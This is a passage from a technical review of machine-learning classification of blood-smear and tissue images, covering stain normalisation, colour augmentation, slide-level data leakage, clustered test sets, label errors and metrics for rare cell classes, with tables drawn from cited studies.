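Single-cell crops cause further problems. The nucleus of a young malaria parasite may be half a micrometre wide. At 0.1 µm per pixel, it covers about 20 of the 4,400 pixels in a red cell, or less than 0.5%, so the percentile in step 5 may exclude it as an outlier. Step 7 assumes that images differ in their darkest colour only because of staining. This is reasonable for large areas of similar tissue, but a basophil full of dark granules contains more dye than a pale monocyte, and scaling each crop separately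 would make the two look more alike. If the stain failed badly, step 2 would discard the nuclei along with the background.

### Comparing normalisation methods

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide the most relevant comparison for blood smears in *Adaptive Stain Normalization for Cross-Domain Medical Histology*. They trained networks on images from some sources and tested them on others, with each of six normalisation methods and with none. One of the six, their own BeerLaNet, learns to separate up to eight light-absorbing substances while the classifier trains, and needs no reference image.

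The table gives average precision for the two detection tasks and accuracy for the other two, all in percent. The six classes in the stage task are all forms of *Plasmodium falciparum*. The last column shows results on lymph-node tissue from a hospital not represented in the training data.

| Method | Finding malaria parasites | Naming the parasite's stage | Finding blood cells | Lymph-node tumour |
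|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalisation | 91.0 | 21.3 | 65.2 | 85.2 |
| Reinhard (matches average colour and spread) | 90.2 | 29.3 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Macenko | 72.0 | 29.6 | 65.4 | 95.9 |
| Vahadane (another way to separate dyes) | 92.1 | 38.8 | 57.6 | 95.9 |
| StainGAN (network that repaints images) | 81.7 | 31.5 | 89.6 | 94.3 |
| LStainNorm (learned colour conversion) | 91.8 | 21.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
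| BeerLaNet | 95.1 | 48.7 | 86.8 | 91.4 |

Macenko normalisation did best on the two-dye tissue it was designed for. On blood smears, it cut parasite detection by 19 points but raised stage accuracy by 8 points, so a method that harms one blood-smear task may help another. Even the best stage accuracy, 48.7%, is too low for clinical use.

Xu and colleagues picked one random training image as the reference for the methods that need one, and another choice could have changed the scores. The stage test sets held only 343 and 261 cells. The sources also differed in microscope and scanner, so the gains don't show the effect of stain alone.

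Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026), in *Staining normalization in histopathology*, isolated the effect of staining differences between laboratories. They sent sections from the same blocks of skin, kidney and colon to 66 laboratories in 11 countries for routine staining, kept other conditions constant, and measured how close each normalised image came to a reference. Macenko normalisation brought the colours closer for kidney and colon, but for skin it made the match worse on three of the four colour measures. On a measure based on a neural network's features, it moved the images of all three tissues further from the reference. For kidney, this distance rose from 69.5 without correction to 106.5, whereas histogram matching, which forces the overall distribution of each colour to equal the reference's, reduced it to 55.4. Histogram matching suits sections from one block because they contain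 nearly the same structures, but on crops of different blood cells it could give a basophil the colours of a lymphocyte.

Matching colours more closely may not improve a classifier. In *A Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Color Normalization Methods in Histopathology*, Jabar, Torkpour and colleagues (2026) trained one network for each of 11 normalisation methods to find and classify cell nuclei, then tested each network on six outside datasets. Panoptic quality, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a network finds and outlines nuclei, averaged 0.33 or 0.34 across the datasets for every method.

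The normalisation methods behaved very differently. Reinhard normalisation visibly tinted all of the white background, and SAStainDiff, a diffusion-based method, added texture to areas that should have been blank. It ranked second from last for preserving the structure of nuclei but tied for the best panoptic quality. Folds and blur elsewhere in an image changed how most methods coloured the healthy tissue, so Jabar and colleagues recommend removing those areas before normalisation.

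Their datasets also differed in magnification, organ and annotation method, which may have hidden any benefit from better colour. The comparison covers one network design and ranks normalisation methods against each other, without an unnormalised baseline. Blood-cell studies often lack this baseline too. For example, Le and colleagues applied Macenko normalisation to every image in their WBCBench entry but report no result without it. *SemaNorm* (2026) adds that large pathology foundation models are already fairly robust to stain variation, and that normalisation matters most for teams that don't use them.

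### Varying the colours during training

Colour augmentation takes the opposite approach and randomly alters the colours of the training images, so that the network trains on many stain colours and learns not to depend on one. The simplest version shifts hue and saturation. A version for tissue separates the two dyes with fixed stain vectors, randomly changes the amount of each, and rebuilds the image.

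Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*, trained networks on tissue from one Dutch hospital and tested them on nine other datasets. The table shows three of these. The prostate slides came from the same hospital but were stained and scanned differently. The score is the AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. All rows include random changes in brightness, contrast and shape.

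| Normalisation | Dye amounts varied | Lymph nodes, Utrecht | Prostate, restained | Colon, Heidelberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.177 | 0.936 | 0.761 |
| None | Yes | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.895 |
| Macenko | No | 0.949 | 0.794 | 0.872 |
| Macenko | Yes | 0.948 | 0.816 | 0.927 |
| Greyscale | No | 0.961 | 0.939 | 0.884 |

An AUC of 0.177 is far worse than guessing. The network consistently ranked normal tissue above tumour, probably because it had learned a colour cue whose link to tumour was reversed in the Utrecht images. Varying the dyes by up to 5% in training removed the problem. Across all nine datasets, this light augmentation without normalisation ranked first among the 38 combinations. Augmentation lowered performance on the training hospital's test images by less than 1% on average.

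Greyscale images did nearly as well in these tests because tissue classes differ mostly in structure. Colour matters more in blood, where eosinophil granules are orange and basophil granules are dark purple. A large random shift in hue could erase that difference. *MorphGen* (2025) warns that the right strength for such shifts is hard to tune and that excessive changes harm performance. A blood-cell team would therefore do better to vary colours only within the range that real laboratories produce.

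Augmentation can't make up for a failed stain either. Training on artificially pale images teaches a network to use whatever evidence remains, but once the deciding feature is invisible, the label has much the same effect as a wrong one, as it does on heavily blurred images.

### A laboratory's stain as a shortcut

Stain color becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of images from two clinics. Infection appears in 80% of the images from clinic A, whose stain is bluish, and in 20% of those from clinic B, whose stain is pinkish. A network that calls every bluish image infected and every pinkish one uninfected is 80% accurate on this set without having learned anything about parasites.

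A network that learns to recognize parasites would still use the stain. By Bayes' rule, an image whose other features are equally typical of both classes has odds of infection of 4 to 1 if it is bluish and 1 to 4 if it is pinkish. At a third clinic with a bluish stain and an infection rate of 5%, most such images would be false alarms. As with magnification, test images from the original clinics would not reveal the problem.

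In *How to learn with intentional mistakes*, Mayer, Gretser and colleagues (2022) studied a public collection of ovarian cancer slides. They found that software could partly identify which hospital a slide came from by its image quality, and that patients from one hospital lived significantly longer than those from another. A network trained on these slides to predict survival could therefore score well by recognising the hospital. The team didn't train one, so how much a network would rely on this shortcut is unknown.

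They measured how well a network trained on slides from one site could tell cancerous tissue from healthy tissue in slides from the other. Pathologists had rated the slides from site A as better overall.

| Training slides | Accuracy at site A | Accuracy at site B |
|---|---|---|
| Site A (higher quality) | 96.2% | 82.2% |
| Site B (lower quality) | 95.3% | 92.4% |
| Both | 96.6% | 93.2% |

Networks trained on the poorer slides scored almost as well on the better ones, but networks trained on the better slides scored clearly lower on the poorer ones. Stain normalisation raised the scores without changing this pattern, so colour was not the main cause. Within site B, which had slides of all three quality grades, the networks also did worst on the poorest slides. Mayer and colleagues conclude that training sets should include slides of medium and low quality.

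The two sites had also saved their images with different amounts of JPEG compression. Normalising the colours would not remove that difference, so a network could still use it to recognise the hospital. A more direct remedy is to collect every class from every laboratory in similar proportions.

### From thin-smear cells to Ugandan field images

Igwezeke, Ugwuishiwu and colleagues (2026), in *MORPHA*, trained a ResNet-50 to classify malaria using the NIH malaria set, which contains images of single cells from thin smears. They then tested it on 2,432 very different images from Uganda. Health workers or researchers had taken these by holding a smartphone to the microscope's eyepiece, and most show whole fields of thick smears. F1 fell from 0.974 on the NIH images to 0.578 on the Ugandan ones, yet the network's mean confidence on the Ugandan images was still 0.947.

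The team tried to reduce this drop by penalising implausible predictions. They measured 79,672 cells in another thin-smear collection, BBBC041, whose labels include the parasite's life stage, and recorded the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of several features for each stage. For single-cell crops only one of these was usable, the average brightness *I*. The training loss became

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\,p\,d, \qquad d = \min_k\left(\frac{I-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

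Here *p* is the predicted probability of infection, *k* indexes the four parasite stages, and *λ* is 0.1. A crop with a brightness of 0.70 is closest to the schizont stage, which has a mean brightness of 0.593 and a standard deviation of 0.102. Its *d* is therefore about 1.1, and predicting infection with *p* = 1 adds 0.11 to the loss.

The researchers compared this constraint with three alternatives. The first used the same formula but replaced the measured numbers with random ones. The other two were label smoothing, described earlier as a remedy for wrong labels, and a confidence penalty. Both discourage extreme probabilities without using any knowledge of parasites. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

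| Training method | F1, NIH cells | F1, Ugandan images | Calibration error, Ugandan images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.974 | 0.578 | 0.483 |
| Measured brightness constraint | 0.973 | 0.699 | 0.352 |
| Random constraint | 0.977 | 0.681 | 0.297 |
| Confidence penalty | 0.974 | 0.740 | 0.253 |
| Label smoothing | 0.969 | 0.757 | 0.200 |

Label smoothing did best, and the constraint did worse than both standard methods. Igwezeke and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the measured values contributed something, because the random ones recovered less of the drop. That evidence is weak, since the difference is 0.018 in F1 and the team trained each network only once. Brightness is also a poor indicator of infection: uninfected cells in BBBC041 average 0.529 and rings 0.509, far less than one standard deviation apart. The constraint probably helped mainly by making the network less confident.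 Mayer and colleagues saw a similar benefit from a cruder method, in which they deliberately reversed up to 15% of the training labels for a group of 15 networks. The group's accuracy on the poorer slides rose by about 7 points.

The constraint also had an advantage over the standard methods because the researchers chose *λ* by its results on the Ugandan images, which a team preparing for a new clinic couldn't do. The choice mattered, since a *λ* of 0.01 gave an F1 of 0.487, worse than plain training.

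None of these figures measures the effect of stain alone. The Ugandan images differ from the NIH crops in stain, camera and smear type, and they show whole fields instead of single cells. The red cells in a thick smear have burst, so a network that learned to detect a dot inside a pale disc no longer has the disc as a cue. Shrinking a whole field to the network's 224 × 224 pixel input also leaves each parasite only a few pixels wide.

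A second experiment suggests that image framing greatly affects detection. The team trained a detector on whole fields from BBBC041 and applied it to 9,645 infected NIH cells. Both collections show thin smears, but the detector proposed a parasite stage for only 17 of the cells, apparently because no single cell filled the frame in its training images. On the Ugandan images, only 2 of its 375 predictions matched any of the 14,409 marked objects.

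The F1 scores are also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of Ugandan images that contain parasites. If that share were 60%, a program that called every image infected would have an F1 of 0.75 for the infected class, about the same as with label smoothing.

### Slides on which the stain failed

There is much less evidence on truly bad slides. The pathologists in Mayer and colleagues' study considered even the poorest slides good enough for diagnosis. *ML in breast cancer IHC* (Urazbayev, Issakhanova and colleagues, 2026) used routine slides from a hospital in Kazakhstan, where every batch included some with poor staining or washing. These slides were stained by immunohistochemistry, in which antibodies carry a brown dye to cells containing a particular protein, while a blue dye marks the other nuclei.

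The images had a yellowish background because the blue channel was about 40 brightness levels too low. This made standard colour thresholds unreliable, but the cells could still be told apart by their stain. The team collected examples of blue nuclei, brown nuclei and other objects from their own slides, and classified each pixel by the examples closest to it in colour. Experts corrected the program's outlines on an independent set of 1,533 cells. The Dice score (equivalent to F1) between the program's outlines and the corrected ones was 94% for blue cells and 92% for brown cells. These scores may be too high because the experts started from the program's outlines instead of drawing new ones.

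The remaining errors match faults in the staining process. The most common error for blue cells was missing them (9%), mainly because weak staining left some without a clear blue colour. For brown cells, it was counting debris as cells (11%), which the researchers attributed to insufficient washing.

Urazbayev and colleagues acknowledge that the method failed on severely degraded slides, but they give no error rate because they excluded those slides from the analysis. By one of the paper's two inconsistent counts, they started with 330 slides, and the program produced no usable result for about half of them. Of the 166 slides in the final set, 125 had the 1,000 or more nuclei that the team considered enough for a reliable result. The scores of 94% and 92% therefore describe only image areas that had already passed selection.

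## Test sets that overstate accuracy

Leaving out bad slides makes a test easier than clinical work. Blood-smear studies more often make it easier by dividing the images at random, which puts cells from the same slide in both the training set and the test set. This is a form of data leakage, in which information about the test images reaches the network during training. Wrong test labels can also distort the measured accuracy, and thousands of cells from a few dozen slides give a much less precise estimate than thousands of independent samples would.

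### Cells from the same slide

Cells on the same slide share a stain, a light setting and a plane of focus. The NIH malaria set has about 200 slides, averaging roughly 138 cells each. If a random 70% of the cells go into the training set, that set will contain about 96 cells from the same slide as a typical test cell.

Recognising the slide can help a network classify cells because the slide partly predicts the label. Fifty of the 200 people were uninfected, so every cell on their slides is labelled "uninfected". A network that identifies one of these slides by its background colour can label the cells correctly without detecting parasites. A slide-disjoint split removes this advantage by keeping all images from a patient or slide in the same part of the data.

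*AI slipping on tiles* (2019) demonstrated the effect by training networks on tissue images with random labels. When the researchers divided small image patches at random between training and test sets, the networks still predicted the test labels better than chance, which they could do only by recognising patients. When each patient's patches stayed in the same set, the networks did no better than chance. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the largest inflation in that work was 41 percentage points. It adds that leakage can also occur between two slides from one patient, or between two patients from one hospital.

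Albzour (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, measured a smaller effect on C-NMC 2019, a public set of leukaemic and normal blood cells. Two simple classifiers using features from a frozen pretrained network had AUCs of 0.920 and 0.916 with a random split. These fell to 0.880 and 0.878 when no patient had cells in both the training and test sets. Leakage might raise the AUC of a network trained from end to end by more, because such a network can memorise how each patient's cells look, but Albzour did not test this.

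Published accuracies on C-NMC 2019 reach 97.9% with random splits, while Albzour's best network scored 81.8% on 1,867 cells from 28 new patients. Leakage probably explains only part of that gap, since the studies also used different networks and test images. The AUCs of Albzour's simple classifiers fell even between two patient-separated tests, to 0.744 and 0.781 on the 28 new patients. Those drops were about 3.5 and 2.5 times as large as the drops from removing leakage, although chance differences between so few patients may have contributed.

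A slide-disjoint split is easy to make for the NIH set because each file name identifies the case. Other collections lack the information needed to make one. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses a public archive of 1,224 tissue images from 230 patients, which has no patient or slide identifiers. Researchers can search the archive for near-identical images, but they can't be sure that a test patient has no images in the training set.

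### The MalariaNet experiment

Hou, He and colleagues (2026), in *MalariaNet*, tested how leakage affects results on the NIH set. MalariaNet is a network with about 21,000 weights, small enough for a microcontroller that costs less than $10. The team trained it and seven other networks on both a random split by cell and a slide-disjoint split, which used about 140 slides for training, 30 for validation and 30 for testing. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, numbers that fix the random choices, including which slides go into the test set.

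| Network | Weights | Accuracy, split by cell (%) | Accuracy, split by slide (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.18 million | 96.15 | 95.90 | −0.25 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.23 million | 96.90 | 96.51 | −0.39 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.01 million | 97.22 | 96.75 | −0.47 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 1.52 million | 97.37 | 96.13 | −1.24 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 340,000 | 97.58 | 96.56 | −1.02 |
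| Tiny-MobileNetV2 | 89,000 | 96.69 | 95.83 | −0.86 |
| SingleStream | 8,000 | 96.28 | 95.37 | −0.91 |
| MalariaNet | 21,000 | 97.06 | 95.61 | −1.45 |

MalariaNet's error rate rose by half, from 2.9% to 4.4%. But its slide-disjoint accuracy ranged from 94.2% to 96.7% over the three runs, so a fall of 1.45 points could be partly chance. Hou and colleagues rely instead on the fact that accuracy fell for all eight networks. This is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments, because every network used the same slides.

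The three largest networks, which started from ImageNet weights, lost the least accuracy. When the team retrained them from random weights, the drop grew from 0.25 to 0.75 points for ResNet-18 and from 0.39 to 0.97 for MobileNetV2, but hardly changed for EfficientNet-B0. Pretraining therefore seems to reduce this kind of inflation for some networks.

The choice of split also changed the conclusions about design. MalariaNet slightly outscored MobileNetV2, which has about 100 times as many weights, with a random split, but scored 0.9 points below it with a slide-disjoint split. MalariaNet has separate modules for stain colour and cell shape, and a third that combines them. Under the random split, simplifying the design in any of four ways lowered the score by 0.37 to 0.78 points, which looked like evidence that every part helped. Under the slide-disjoint split, the simplified versions scored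 between 0.24 points lower and 0.08 points higher than the full network, well within the variation between runs.

A modified final layer appeared to help more when the network was trained with the random split. The team trained the original and modified networks on NIH cells and tested them on BBBC041, whose cells come from another laboratory and carry a different parasite species, *Plasmodium vivax*. The modified network scored 7 points higher after training with the random split (70.8% versus 63.8%), but only 1.8 points higher after slide-disjoint training (55.0% versus 53.2%). The 1.8-point gain was smaller than the variation between runs, and in one run the modified network did worse.

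Hou and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to leakage. Neither training set included BBBC041 images, so their experiment shows that the gain was unreliable more clearly than it shows what caused it. The random split also changes training, because the network is trained on cells from all 200 slides instead of 140, and the researchers decide when to stop based on its accuracy on cells from slides already used in training.

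The team then degraded the slide-disjoint test images with colour casts, sensor noise, blur and lower resolution, in five steps of increasing severity. On clean images, the eight networks scored within 1.4 points of one another. At the most severe level, scores ranged from 62.4% (MobileNetV3-Small) to 77.1% (ResNet-18), with MalariaNet second at 73.8%. Each network's drop varied by 5 to 9 points between runs, so the exact order is uncertain. The degradation was simulated, and real blur and poor staining could produce a different ranking.

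The most informative test used MP-IDB, which contains the same parasite species, *Plasmodium falciparum*, and comes from a European laboratory. Without retraining, MalariaNet detected 74.0% of 1,185 infected cells and correctly classified 82.7% of 2,000 uninfected ones. Its accuracy was 79.5%, about 16 points below the slide-disjoint result on NIH cells. On BBBC041, where the species also differed, the network classified most cells as infected, with a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 18.0%.

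Some of the 16-point drop may come from how the researchers cut out the cells. Experts had marked the infected cells in MP-IDB, but the team used its own software to outline the uninfected ones. The researchers argue that poor outlines would mainly have lowered specificity, which was higher than sensitivity, so the outlines are probably not the main cause. The network's accuracy still apparently fell far more when it was tested on another laboratory's images than when leakage was removed.

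### Thousands of cells from thirty slides

If a network's errors on different cells were independent, the 95% interval around an accuracy *p* measured on *n* cells would be about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MalariaNet's slide-disjoint test sets held 3,320 to 4,719 cells, which gives an interval of about ±0.6 points. But errors cluster. If one slide is too pale, the network may miss many of its parasites, and a second missed parasite on that slide reveals little that the first did not. For slides with *m* cells each, the design effect measures how much this clustering inflates the variance:

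$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between errors on two cells from the same slide. Even a weak correlation matters when slides hold many cells. With 111 cells per slide and a *ρ* of 0.027, *D* is about 4, so 3,320 cells carry about as much information as 830 independent ones. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of *D*, so it roughly doubles.

Hou and colleagues estimated the real interval with a bootstrap by slide. They drew 30 slides at random from the 30 in the test set, allowing repeats, and calculated the accuracy on those slides. They repeated this 20,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. It was ±1.2 points for two of the seeds and ±3.3 points for the third. The design effects ranged from 4 to 27. At 27, a test set of 4,719 cells gives an accuracy estimate only as precise as one from about 175 independent cells.

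Photographing more cells on the same slides soon stops helping. However large *m* becomes, 30 slides can't provide more information than 30/*ρ* independent cells, or about 1,100 if *ρ* is 0.027. More slides from more patients would raise that limit.

Albzour's leukaemia results show how much the unit of analysis matters. A test that treated the 1,867 cells as independent gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁷¹ for the difference in AUC between the best network and a small transformer. When Albzour resampled whole patients instead, the 95% intervals overlapped, at 0.767 to 0.934 for the best network and 0.468 to 0.797 for the transformer. Twenty-eight patients are too few to justify near-certainty that the networks differ. The overlap doesn't prove that they are equal, however, because both classified the same patients and a paired comparison could be more precise.

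The problem also affects formal guarantees. In *PathoSafe*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper limit on a malaria network's risk of error on degraded images. When they treated cells as independent, the limit was 0.054, but it held in only 20% of repeated slide-disjoint splits. A valid limit, calculated by slide, was about 0.27, which is too loose to be of much use. They estimate that their guarantee needs about 38 independent slides, but the split provides about 30.

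### Wrong labels in the test set

A wrong test label turns a correct answer into an apparent error. Suppose a two-class test set has a share *e* of wrong labels, unrelated to the classifier's own mistakes. A classifier with a true accuracy of *a* then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 95%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. But if a classifier has learned the annotators' mistakes, as the network trained on dermatologists' labels did, the test set overstates its accuracy.

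Label errors in a test set distort scores more for rare classes. Suppose the test set is the earlier example of 10,000 white cells, with 95 correct "blast" labels, 198 wrong ones and 5 missed blasts. A perfect classifier finds all 100 blasts, but only 95 of these match the labels. Its measured accuracy is 98.0%, while its F1 for blasts is 2 × 95 / (100 + 293), or 0.48. A classifier that repeated the reader's mistakes would score higher on both measures, even though it is worse at identifying blasts.

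Laboratories try to reduce such errors by having several people read each slide. Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites*, used WHO's three-reader method on blood from 300 patients with fever in Ghana. Two microscopists read each slide independently, and a certified expert settled their disagreements. The team compared all these readings, and those from an automated microscope called miLab, with the results of PCR, a test that detects the parasite's DNA.

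| Reader | Sensitivity against PCR (%) | Specificity against PCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First microscopist | 87.5 | 100.0 |
| Second microscopist | 59.6 | 96.9 |
| Three-reader result | 85.6 | 98.0 |
| miLab | 94.2 | 99.0 |

The three-reader panel did much better than the second microscopist but slightly worse than the first. The expert never sees an infection that both microscopists miss, so the panel misses it too, and the expert can side with the wrong microscopist when they disagree. The panel missed 15 of the 104 infections, while miLab missed 6. If the panel had been the reference, at least nine of miLab's correct detections would have counted as false alarms.

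A reference test that misses infections can also make a program look more accurate than it is. In *Patient-level performance evaluation of a smartphone-based malaria diagnostic application*, Yu, Mohammed and colleagues (2023) tested Malaria Screener in Sudan. The app reads thick smears through a phone fixed to the microscope. Its sensitivity was 100% against expert microscopy but 89.6% against PCR. PCR found eight infections that the microscopists missed, and the app detected only three of them.

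PCR can detect fewer than five parasites per microlitre, so some infections it finds may not be visible on the slide. It is the better reference for whether a patient is infected, but an expert panel is fairer for judging how well a program reads an image. Neither PCR nor a patient's diagnosis can show whether a particular cell is a band neutrophil, so tests of cell classification still depend on panels.

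### Excluding, copying and reusing test images

Fuhad and colleagues set aside 1,397 doubtful cells from the NIH set and reported 99.23% accuracy on a random split of the rest. They had good reason not to train on doubtful labels, but a clinic can't remove its doubtful cells. If the network classified half of the 1,397 excluded cells correctly, its accuracy on the full set would be 96.7%. A fairer procedure is to have experts settle the labels of doubtful test cells, keep those cells in the test set, and report how many remain unresolved.

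Excluding patients has a similar effect. Yu and colleagues left out ten people with *Plasmodium vivax* because the app handled only *Plasmodium falciparum*, but a clinic doesn't know the species before testing. A few missing results can also change the measured sensitivity when infections are rare. Appiah, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of the National Library of Medicine (NLM) Screener Application*, tested the same app on 300 blood donors in Ghana. Their summary gives a sensitivity of 38.9% (7 of 18 infections), but their results table covers only 295 donors and gives 43.8% (7 of 16). Counting the five missing results as negative would explain the difference, though the paper gives no reason for it.

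Resampling before the split puts copies of the same image in both the training and test sets. Suppose a team repeats 20 rare images 500 times each and then assigns 20% of all images to the test set. Each rare image will have about 100 copies in the test set and 400 in the training set, so measured sensitivity will mostly reflect memorisation. *Data leakage detection in machine learning code* calls this overlap leakage and notes that artificial examples made by interpolation also cause it, because they carry information from test images into training.

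Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, measured the effect of such mistakes. On tissue from 110 lung-cancer slides, creating altered copies of the images before the split raised F1 by 46.0%. Spreading each patient's patches across the sets, without making copies beforehand, raised it by 21.8%. On CT scans, which are not microscopy, oversampling before the split raised F1 by 71.2% in a task where the correct procedure gave poor results. Both lung-tissue figures compare single trained networks, so their exact size is uncertain.

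A drop in F1 can come from a change in the mix of classes rather than from leakage. *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?* describes a breast-cancer study that tripled many of its positive patches by adding rotated copies before splitting the data. F1 was 86.4% on the resulting test set and 77.1% on 30 separate patients. Balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the mix of classes, fell only from 85.3% to 84.6%, so most of the fall in F1 probably came from the smaller share of positive patches among the separate patients.

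To avoid overstating accuracy, *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer* recommends dividing the data by patient before cutting slides into patches, normalising colours, selecting features or tuning settings. Resampling then applies only to the training set.

Tuning on the test set is harder to notice, because no image appears in both the training and test sets. Suppose a team tries 20 settings on 85 patients, and each setting has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance moves each result by about 4 points, so the best of the 20 would score about 88% if the results were independent. Settings tested on the same patients tend to make the same errors, which reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. The MORPHA team gave itself this kind of advantage when it used the Ugandan test images to choose the strength of its constraint.

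Yu and colleagues chose their app's threshold at one site and tested it on 85 patients at another, where accuracy was 74.1% and specificity 51.1%. The app averaged its confidence over all suspected parasites, so one convincing speck could produce the same score as 100 parasites. After the study, the researchers based the diagnosis on the number of suspected parasites instead, and accuracy on the same patients rose to 91.8%. The new rule makes sense, but they adopted it after seeing how the old one did on those patients, so a test on new patients is needed to show how much of the 18-point gain is real.

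### From a random split to a clinical study

Each test in the table covers more of what happens in a clinic than the one above it, provided the team finalizes the network and its threshold before testing.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random split by cell | Whether the network can learn these labels at all | Accuracy on new slides |
| Slide-disjoint split | Accuracy on new patients from the same laboratory | Other stains, microscopes and cameras |
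| Images from another laboratory | How far accuracy falls when equipment and methods change | Smears that nobody selected or cropped in advance |
| Standard slide panel | How a complete system compares with human readers on the same slides | Local smears and the usual mix of patients |
| Prospective study of consecutive patients | Sensitivity and specificity per patient in routine work, including failed slides if the team counts them | Other populations, and whether patients receive better treatment |

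Developers can test a classifier on another laboratory's images during development. *Automated detection and staging of malaria parasites from cytological smears* used image sets from six research centres and kept one centre's set for testing. However, the parasites came from laboratory cultures, so even that centre's images didn't represent patients' blood.

WHO's standard set of 55 slides for assessing microscopists can also test a whole system. *Performance of a fully‐automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation slide* reports how EasyScan GO, an automated slide scanner, performed on this set. The scanner correctly classified 94.3% of slides as positive or negative and identified the species on 82.9%. Only half of its parasite counts were acceptably accurate, but that was enough for WHO's top grade in counting, which shows how much expert counts vary too.

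Results from a prospective study apply to the kind of patient it enrolled. Addae and colleagues enrolled people with fever as they arrived at three clinics and found that miLab's specificity was 99.0% against PCR. In *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings*, the same device had a specificity of 89.4% against thin-smear microscopy on 400 samples. The different reference standard accounts for an unknown part of that gap.

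Measured sensitivity also depends on parasite density. Yu and colleagues tested Malaria Screener on 40 infected patients, only one of whom had fewer than 1,000 parasites per microlitre, so the 100% sensitivity they found against microscopy is almost no evidence that the program detects light infections. A newer program, run on images from both sites, found all 51 infections above 10,000 parasites per microlitre but only 4 of 8 below 1,000.

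The Ghanaian blood donors had no symptoms, and an experienced microscopist found parasites in only 5 of the 18 who tested positive by PCR. Malaria Screener flagged 7 of the 18, but it also flagged 111 uninfected donors. Appiah and colleagues used the app's default threshold and a magnification setting of 40×, so the setup, as well as the lighter infections, may have contributed to the poor result. Screening with those settings would have led the blood bank to discard 37% of its donations unnecessarily.

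## Which metrics reveal failure on rare classes

Even with a well-designed test, a team can overlook failure on a rare class if it reports only one summary number. Some metrics barely change when a classifier misses every rare cell, and others give a class with two images as much influence as a class with thousands. Every summary number also gives a relative weight to missed cells and false alarms, usually without anyone having chosen that weight deliberately.

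### One network at three cut-offs

In the earlier bell-curve example, a network scores 10,000 white cells, of which 100 are blasts. A cut-off of 2.30 gives this confusion matrix:

| True class | Called blast | Called other |
|---|---|---|
| Blast | 76 | 24 |
| Other | 106 | 9,794 |

The next table adds the two cut-offs from the earlier example and a program that never labels a cell as a blast. The last three rows use the same network.

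| Cut-off | Blasts found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 for blasts | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blast calls | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3.03 | 49 | 12 | 99.4% | 74.4% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 2.30 | 76 | 106 | 98.7% | 87.5% | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| 1.50 | 93 | 661 | 93.3% | 93.2% | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

Accuracy measures how often the classifier is right on this mix of cells. The program that finds no blasts has higher accuracy than the classifier at the cut-offs that find 76 and 93 of them.

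Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on each class. It is highest at the cut-off of 1.50, where seven of every eight cells called blasts are false alarms. Those 661 false alarms lower it only slightly because they are a small share of the 9,900 ordinary cells.

Macro-F1 takes precision into account, but a high F1 on the common class can inflate it. At 3.03, macro-F1 is 0.80 although the network misses half the blasts, because the F1 for ordinary cells is 0.997 and has half the weight in the average.

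The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the predicted and true classes. It uses all four cells of the matrix, written here as true and false positives (*TP*, *FP*) and true and false negatives (*TN*, *FN*):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for random guessing. Its formula is undefined for a program that never labels a cell as a blast, so by convention that program scores 0. The coefficient reveals this failure, but its value depends on the class mix. At the cut-off of 1.50, it would be 0.86 instead of 0.33 if there were equal numbers of blasts and other cells and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

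Macro-specificity, the average of the classes' specificities, is almost useless when there are many classes. WBCBench (Tian et al.) lists values from 0.994 to 0.996 for the ten best entries and 0.994 for both baselines. On this metric, the tenth-placed entry ties with the winner, and the second-placed entry ties with the baselines. Each misclassified cell is a false positive for only one of the 13 classes, and that class's specificity is calculated over all the cells outside it, of which there are at least 8,289. An error rate of 5% therefore lowers macro-specificity by less than 0.01. A classifier that labelled every cell a segmented neutrophil would still have a macro-specificity of 0.923, although its macro-F1 would be 0.05.

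The choice between the more useful metrics can also change a ranking. The third-placed team would have beaten the second on balanced accuracy (0.742 versus 0.733), but the second had a higher macro-F1 because its predictions had higher precision.

### Precision at the clinic's prevalence

Clinicians call precision the positive predictive value: the chance that a positive result is correct. It follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, written here as *Se*, *Sp* and π. True positives make up a share π × *Se* of everything tested, and false positives make up (1 − π)(1 − *Sp*), so

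$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi\,Se}{\pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)}$$

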